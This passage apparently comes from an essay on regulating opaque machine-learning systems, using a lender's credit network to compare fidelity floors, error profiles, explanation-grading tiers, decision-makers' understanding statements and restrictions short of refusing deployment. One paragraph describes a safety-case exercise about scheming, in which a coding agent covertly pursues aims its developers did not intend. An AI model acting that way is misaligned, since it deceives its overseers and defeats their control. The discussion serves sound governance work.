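Long sequences of actions are harder still, because each added step lowers the chance that readable rules cover the whole task. If the rules decided 95% of an agent's steps, and the uncovered steps fell at random, the rules would decide every step of a 20-step task only about 36% of the time, and every step of a 50-step task about 8% of the time. A single uncovered step, such as choosing which account to work on, may also determine everything that follows. The bank can still use readable rules to restrict particular actions, for example by blocking the deletion of any account whose owner hasn't asked for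 it. Such a rule limits the damage and gives a clear reason for each blocked deletion, but it doesn't explain why the agent tried to delete the account.

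## Criteria for a tolerable bound and for refusing deployment

Even after an organisation has confined its model as far as it can, some decisions or actions will usually stay unexplained. Someone then has to judge whether the organisation may deploy the model. A regulator could set the limit on how much may stay unexplained in five main ways.

| Criterion | What someone must measure | Who can check it | How it fails |
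|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed floor, such as 95% fidelity or 70% coverage | How often the explanation matches the model, or how many cases readable rules decide | Anyone with the outputs and the rules | The same figure can conceal very different results for different people |
| Floor for the worst-served group | Fidelity or coverage in each group | An auditor who knows who belongs to which group | It misses groups nobody recorded, and small groups can fall below it by chance |
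| Limit on harm relative to the best readable alternative | The errors of both models on the same cases, and the cost of each error | A regulator with data on outcomes | Outcomes may be unknown, costs are disputed, and the lender may not look hard for an alternative |
| Test for a named concern | How the model behaves on that concern | The regulator who named it | It misses faults that nobody foresaw |
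| Categorical bar on certain uses | Whether the system and its use fall under the bar | A court, often from documents | It keeps out good systems, and organisations can exploit its definitions |

A fixed floor on fidelity is easy to apply, but a lender can meet it without explaining any more decisions. The tree that mismatches the network on 4,000 of 100,000 applications has a fidelity of 96%. If the lender added 100,000 applications strong enough for both models to approve, fidelity would rise to 98%, but the same 4,000 applicants would have no explanation. A regulator who sets a floor therefore has to choose the test cases too.

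With a floor for each group, much depends on how the regulator summarises the differences. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) uses the largest gap between any group and the average, and also the mean gap between pairs of groups. If there are $G$ groups and $Q_p$ is the fidelity in group $p$, the mean gap is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{p<q}\lvert Q_p - Q_q\rvert,$$

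where $M = G(G-1)/2$ is the number of pairs and the sum counts each pair once.

Suppose nine of ten equal-sized groups have a fidelity of 98% and the tenth has 60%. The tenth group is 34 percentage points below the average, but the mean gap between pairs of groups is only 7.6 points, because most pairs don't include the tenth group. A regulator who wants to protect the worst-served group should therefore look at that group's own fidelity.

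A small group can fall below a fidelity floor by chance. If true fidelity is 96% everywhere, a group of 50 people has about a 1.4% chance of falling below a 90% floor, so one or two of 100 such groups probably would. A group can also get explanations that match the model but change completely after a trivial change to the application. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) therefore measures stability as well as fidelity. In its tests of six explanation methods on three data sets, differences between groups were more likely when the model was complex and non-linear, which is when a lender is most likely to need such a method.

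A categorical bar, such as the one European judges set for screening air passengers, needs no statistics, so a refused applicant could invoke it herself. It can also reflect differences that no percentage captures. *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* (Sullivan, 2022) compares COMPAS with an invented model that predicts cancer risk. Both are opaque and use a person's zip code. A doctor can reasonably offer someone extra screening because cancer is common where she lives. But if a judge refuses parole because reoffending is common in the prisoner's zip code, the prisoner can reply that the decision should depend on what he himself would do. Even if the two models were equally accurate and equally well explained, the explanation would be adequate only in the medical case.

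### Why no single percentage suits every use

*Inductive risk* is the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Many philosophers argue that if an error would harm people, scientists should ask for more evidence before accepting the hypothesis. Sullivan's *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* applies this idea to opaque models.

Sullivan compares two neural networks built in much the same way. One tells melanomas from healthy moles in photographs. The other supposedly infers sexual orientation from faces, and its developers wanted it to support a theory about the origins of sexual orientation. Doctors already had independent evidence that a mole's appearance indicates cancer. The link between facial shape and sexual orientation is scientifically controversial, and people have used similar claims about faces to justify racism and eugenics. Sullivan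 concludes that the second network needs more evidence from outside the model that the pattern it found is real.

The network also needs closer internal inspection to confirm that it uses the pattern its developers describe. When researchers mapped the parts of each face that most affected the result, they found that the network relied heavily on make-up and hairstyle. That undermined its value as evidence about facial shape.

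Sullivan limits her conclusion to whether a model can explain something about the world, and she leaves open whether high stakes raise or lower the need for transparency in deployment. But the basic reasoning also applies to a lender. Suppose that the network saves an average of $b$ dollars per unexplained decision compared with a readable model, before counting wrongful refusals, and that each wrongful refusal costs the applicant $c$ dollars. If a share $p$ of these decisions are wrongful refusals, the savings exceed the harm only when

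$$p < \frac{b}{c}.$$

Suppose each unexplained decision saves $20. If a wrongful refusal costs $50, as it might for a credit card, up to 40% of the unexplained decisions could be wrongful refusals before the harm outweighed the saving. For a mortgage, where a wrongful refusal might cost $20,000, the limit is 0.1%. To rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence, a reviewer would need to check 6 card files or about 3,000 mortgage files and find no wrongful refusals. The lender's review of 300 files, which found none, would be more than enough for cards but far too small for mortgages.

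British regulators have reached a similar view without doing the calculations. In *Explaining why the computer says ‘no’* (2019), written for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Karen Croxson, Philippe Bracke and Carsten Jung propose "sufficient interpretability", the point at which the demand for explanations balances the cost of supplying them. They expect strong demand from someone refused a mortgage, who may be able to use the explanation to improve her next application, and little from office workers whose heating a model controls. A senior manager who answers for the mortgage model would need to understand more of it than the borrower does. The proposal is sensible, but it includes no method for finding the balance.

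### Applying the criteria to the lender

The lender's 4,000 mismatches might be spread evenly, or half of them might fall on applicants under 25, who make up 5% of the total. Suppose also that the network wrongly refuses 1,000 people, that the best readable model would wrongly refuse 1,300, and that the two would make equally many bad loans. With some invented thresholds, the criteria give these results:

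| Criterion | Mismatches spread evenly | Half of them on under-25s |
|---|---|---|
| At least 95% fidelity overall | Permits the network | Permits the network |
| At least 90% fidelity in each age group | Permits it, with 96% in both groups | Bars it, with 60% among under-25s |
| No more harm than the best readable model | Permits it if the advantage survives appeals | The same |
| An acceptable gap in approval rates between age groups | Depends on the gap | Depends on the gap |
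| No opaque model may refuse credit | Bars it | Bars it |

The criteria conflict because people can object to different things. Someone who cares only about the number of wrongful refusals will choose the network in both cases, since it wrongly refuses 300 fewer people. Someone who thinks young applicants deserve explanations as good as anyone else's will reject it in the concentrated case. The regulator worried about approval rates can compare the network's own rates directly, wherever the mismatches fall. A categorical bar applies however many wrongful refusals the network prevents, because it is meant to protect something its supporters think the lender may not trade for accuracy.

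Switching to the readable model to give one group better explanations could also harm that group. If 50 of the 300 extra people it would wrongly refuse are under 25, a lender that dropped the network for the sake of young applicants would wrongly refuse 50 more of them.

The comparison of harm should count the errors that remain after appeals, because readable reasons help people find mistakes. Suppose appeals reverse 35% of the readable model's wrongful refusals but only 10% of the network's. The readable model would then leave 845 people wrongly refused and the network 900, so the network's advantage of 300 before appeals would become a disadvantage of 55. But if a loan officer made a fresh decision on every application the network refused, and that also reversed 35% of the errors, the network would leave only 650 people wrongly refused.

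### Presumptions based on errors

All of these comparisons need figures that the lender may prefer to keep private. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg treat organisations that make important decisions about people as agents of the public, which can't easily see whether an organisation uses secrecy for good reasons or to hide poor work. Companies usually say that disclosure would reveal trade secrets or let applicants cheat. Cofone and Strandburg propose first disclosing information that creates neither risk.

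They would have the organisation publish the distribution of outcomes across groups and an *error profile*, which gives the rates of wrongful refusal and wrongful approval for the whole population and for each important group. What happens next depends on the pattern:

- If both kinds of error are rare in every group, the design is probably sound. A commercial lender then has its strongest case for keeping some details secret.
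- If both kinds are common everywhere, the organisation must justify using the model at all. A crude model may be acceptable for a first sift before a closer review, but there is little reason to keep it secret.
- If the rates are moderate and one kind of error is much more common, the organisation must explain why. Some imbalances are justified. For example, wrongly denying food stamps to a family in need is almost certainly worse than wrongly granting them.
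- If the errors fall more heavily on one group, or take a more harmful form there, Cofone and Strandburg presume that something is wrong with the design. With COMPAS, overall error rates were similar for black and white defendants, but black defendants were more often wrongly predicted to reoffend.

The organisation can rebut the presumption with a good explanation. If it can't, a regulator can order disclosure in stages, beginning with the model's purpose and the sources of its data. More sensitive details might go only to an independent auditor, a specialist agency or a court that keeps them confidential. Cofone and Strandburg prefer public disclosure where possible, because auditors and agencies can have interests of their own.

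They also offer a way to test the claim that applicants would cheat. Suppose a charity wants staff devoted to community service. If it selects people who have volunteered ten hours a week for five years, almost nobody will fake that to get the job. If it selects anyone who has volunteered ten hours in total, many people could fake that, but the charity would also choose badly by using that rule. An accurate model is therefore usually hard to cheat, and a model that already makes many errors has less accuracy to lose to cheating.

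Suppose 400 of the lender's 1,000 wrongful refusals fall on under-25s. That is 8% of that age group, compared with about 0.6% of everyone else, so the lender would have to explain the difference even if its tree matched the network equally well in both groups. It might reply that young people have short credit histories. Cofone and Strandburg would want the public or a regulator, rather than the lender, to decide whether better data would be worth the cost.

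The lender can only estimate its wrongful refusals. Cofone and Strandburg accept estimates, for example from a more careful review of a sample, and say that unequal outcomes can support a presumption even without known errors. If an organisation has no error profile at all, they suggest that policymakers might ban further use of the model. This strong sanction is probably useful, since it stops a lender from benefiting by not measuring. However, they leave experts and politicians to decide which error rates count as low. Their scheme also does little for someone who wants the reason for her own refusal, because a model's errors can be few and evenly spread while her refusal remains unexplained.

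### Grading the method of explanation

If the lender does have to explain its network, a regulator needs to know whether the lender's explanation tool is any good. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) proposes grading such tools on five tiers, called TRUST. The paper applies the tiers to four methods. Iterative random forest (iRF) looks for stable combinations of features in biological data. CD-T traces which words and internal parts led a language model to the grade it gave a prostate cancer. SPEX hides words in a prompt to find which combinations affect the answer. GCT turns a model of brain activity into hypotheses that people can read.

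| Tier | Evidence required | iRF | CD-T | SPEX | GCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Task-aligned foundations | The model predicts well, and the explanation is faithful and useful to particular people for a particular task | Robust | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 2. Rigorous epistemic grounding | Independent experts have checked the explanations, ideally without knowing which are genuine | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
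| 3. Unifying semantic understanding | Explanations stay stable after small changes and mean the same to different readers | Robust | Partial | Unaddressed | Partial |
| 4. Scope transferability | The method works on dozens of varied tasks, and its limits are known | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 5. Targeted prospective validation | The explanation led to a new prediction or intervention that a later test confirmed | Robust | Unaddressed | Unaddressed | Robust |

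The heart-disease study that used a version of iRF shows what the higher tiers involve. Biologists reviewed the genes and gene interactions the method had picked, mixed with weaker and random ones, without knowing which were which. Laboratory experiments later confirmed four of the five the method suggested. By contrast, urologists found that CD-T highlighted medically relevant words, but the internal parts it identified don't correspond to steps in a diagnosis. Sanchez and Yu doubt that doctors can reliably translate between these parts and diagnostic steps.

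The fifth tier would expose a tree like the one that used late payments in place of card debt, because the tree's predictions about removing a late payment would fail when the lender tested them on the network.

Yu helped develop all four methods, and iRF inspired the framework, so iRF's top score is unsurprising. Other researchers would need to apply the tiers to methods they hadn't built. Sanchez and Yu regard a method that satisfies all five tiers as a foundation for safe deployment, but none of the four is robust on every tier. They don't say which tiers a bank would need for a particular decision. The grades apply to the method, so a method could score well and still leave most of a model unexplained.

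### Assessing the people who approve a system

A good explanation doesn't help much if the person who approves the system hasn't understood it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that approval without understanding is becoming common. Developers of the most advanced AI systems write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Writing one used to be good evidence that the developers understood the system, but now they often write under time pressure, and AI can produce a coherent document that nobody has thought through.

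Barrett and colleagues propose that the people preparing a decision write down why the available understanding is good enough for it. This record, the *understanding basis*, covers whether the safety argument is consistent, how evidence supports it, what simplifications it makes, and whether those simplifications are true enough for this decision. It also compares the argument with knowledge from other fields and explains any surprising differences.

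The decision-maker then writes a *personal understanding statement*. She must show that she understands the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision and its consequences, and why she is facing this decision instead of an alternative. She should be able to reason about each of these, explain it, predict what a change would do, challenge it, and say how it might need revising. Proposed tests include defending the safety case without automated help and finding the flaw in a plausible piece of AI-generated reasoning. She may rely on other people's expertise, but she must say where she does and why that is justified.

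She must also list what she doesn't understand and assess how far she grasps each item and whether her decision depends on it. She can leave a gap alone if the decision doesn't depend on it. Otherwise, she has to fill it, justify relying on someone who does understand, or treat it as a reason not to decide. She then judges her understanding to be sufficient, sufficient with reservations, or insufficient. For the lender's manager, not knowing the network's exact weights could be harmless, but not knowing why the tree fails for 40% of young applicants probably wouldn't be.

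Barrett and colleagues tried this for 12 weeks with a team of four and two supporting researchers. In their main scenario, an invented robot company wants to use an AI coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5. The team started from DeepMind's own safety case about *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers didn't intend. That case covered only use inside Google. The team took its threshold for severe harm to be over a billion dollars, whereas the robot company wanted to keep losses below $10 million. The team concluded that it couldn't justify the proposed deployment. It narrowed the use, added controls, and changed the question to whether the company should invest in more controls and evidence.

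This result is useful because the exercise changed the decision as well as the paperwork. Writing the personal statements also made team members notice gaps in their understanding. But the company was fictional, much of the evidence didn't exist, and nobody took the tests designed for the decision-maker. Barrett and colleagues also leave open what would justify a chief executive in relying on a technical director, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. In a large company, most of what the chief executive knows about the system could come through such a chain.

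### The argument for not deploying an opaque system

Barrett and colleagues treat some gaps in understanding as reasons not to decide. A more general argument for keeping an opaque system out of use has three premises:

1. An organisation that makes a serious decision about someone must be able to give an adequate account of it.
2. If too much of a model is unexplained, the organisation can't give that account.
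3. Nothing else can supply what is missing.

It follows that the organisation shouldn't use such a model for serious decisions.

The duty to give an account of a decision is most convincing when people ask why it was made in order to check the criteria. *Deep opacity and AI* links this question to the worry that a decision rests on the wrong criteria, such as a bias against foreigners. In a lottery, nobody can say why one ticket won and another didn't, but the organisers can explain why they chose a lottery and show that they ran it fairly. An account of the procedure can be enough in some cases, so the premise holds only if such an account can count as "adequate".

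The claim that too much opacity prevents an account is trivially true if "too much" means whatever prevents one, and often false if it means a percentage. In the lender's concentrated case, the tree is wrong about 40% of under-25s, but the lender could still truthfully tell many of them what change would have led to approval. That wouldn't answer an applicant who asked why a short credit history should count against her. Since whether the opacity matters depends on the question, the bound is better defined by the questions the organisation must be able to answer.

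The premise about substitutes is weakest for lending. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that opacity makes a decision less legitimate, yet it lists credible substitutes for cases where nobody can explain each decision. An organisation can publish stable principles about what its model will and won't do, send short letters with reasons, and let people ask for a second look. Principles are useful if someone can check that the model follows them, and letters help only if the reasons they give are true. A second look is the best of these substitutes, because the loan officer's reasons are the actual reasons for the new decision.

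An AI agent that permanently deletes a customer's records leaves no time for review. Review is also of little use when the reviewer has only the model's output to go on, as an official might if an opaque program flagged an air passenger. The argument for refusing deployment is much stronger in both cases.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if failing to give an account is worse than losing the system's benefits. If the lender doesn't deploy the network, it will wrongly reject 300 more applicants. At $50 each for credit cards, that is $15,000, but at $20,000 each for mortgages, it is $6 million. Those applicants would never learn that the network would have approved them, so they are unlikely to complain, and a regulator who hears only from people harmed by opaque models may underestimate this harm. Refusing to deploy a medical model could leave some patients'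 diseases undetected.

According to a commentary on cdbf.ch, a Swiss site on banking law, banks could also lose better ways of managing risk, because existing guidelines on model risk would in effect prohibit the most advanced AI models if regulators applied them strictly. But Rudin's comparisons give some reason to doubt that the advanced models are better for credit data.

It therefore matters who has to prove the benefit. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) recommends against deploying an opaque system by default, unless it clearly improves outcomes, streamlines processes or needs fewer resources for the same output. Putting the burden on the organisation is reasonable, since it has the data. But almost any automated system saves staff time, so this default would rarely prevent deployment. A stricter version would count only benefits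 to the people whose cases the system decides. The lender would then have to show that the network spares 300 people, and that it isn't using the network only to save on staff.

### Restrictions short of refusal

Before forbidding a system, a regulator who isn't satisfied with it can require disclosure, require people to review the unexplained cases, narrow the system's use, or permit it only for a limited time. These measures are listed from mildest to most severe, and she can combine them. She should usually choose the mildest one that deals with the problem.

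Disclosure places little burden on the lender and suits a case where nobody yet knows whether anything is wrong. It doesn't correct decisions by itself, so it is too weak once the regulator has found a serious fault.

Officers can correct decisions by reviewing the cases where the tree and the network disagree. If an officer spends 15 minutes on each of the 4,000 mismatches, the work takes 1,000 hours, or about half a year for one person. If the mismatches are concentrated among under-25s, the lender could start with the 2,000 in that group, which would take 500 hours. The officers would still miss errors that the tree and the network share. This kind of review wouldn't work for a language model that writes freely to customers, because nobody could list the mismatches.

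Restricting a model's use is the better choice when the harm comes from a recognisable kind of case. The regulator could allow the network for credit cards but not for mortgages. She could also let it approve loans but never refuse them, so that every refusal would come from a person who could give reasons. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) discuss similar measures for banks in *Managing explanations*. According to nocash.ro's summary, they suggest that regulators could restrict complex models to certain kinds of risk when banks calculate how much capital they must hold, or set a minimum for the calculated figure. Such a limit reduces the damage from an error that nobody can explain, but the bank loses some of the model's advantage when the model is right.

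Time-limited permission is the most severe because the lender must stop using the network unless it earns a renewal. It makes sense when the missing evidence will become available by a known date. For example, the regulator could allow the network for three years while the lender approves a random sample of the people it would refuse, and renew the permission only if their repayments confirm the expected advantage. The regulator should fix the required result at the start. After three years the lender may have dismissed the officers who could do the work, which would make it hard for the regulator to refuse renewal, so the lender should keep the readable model in working order throughout.

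None of these measures would be enough if a single unexplained action could do irreparable harm before anyone noticed. Disclosure and review would come too late, and a time limit would only shorten the period of danger. The regulator would have good reason to refuse permission unless restricting the model's use could rule out that action completely.
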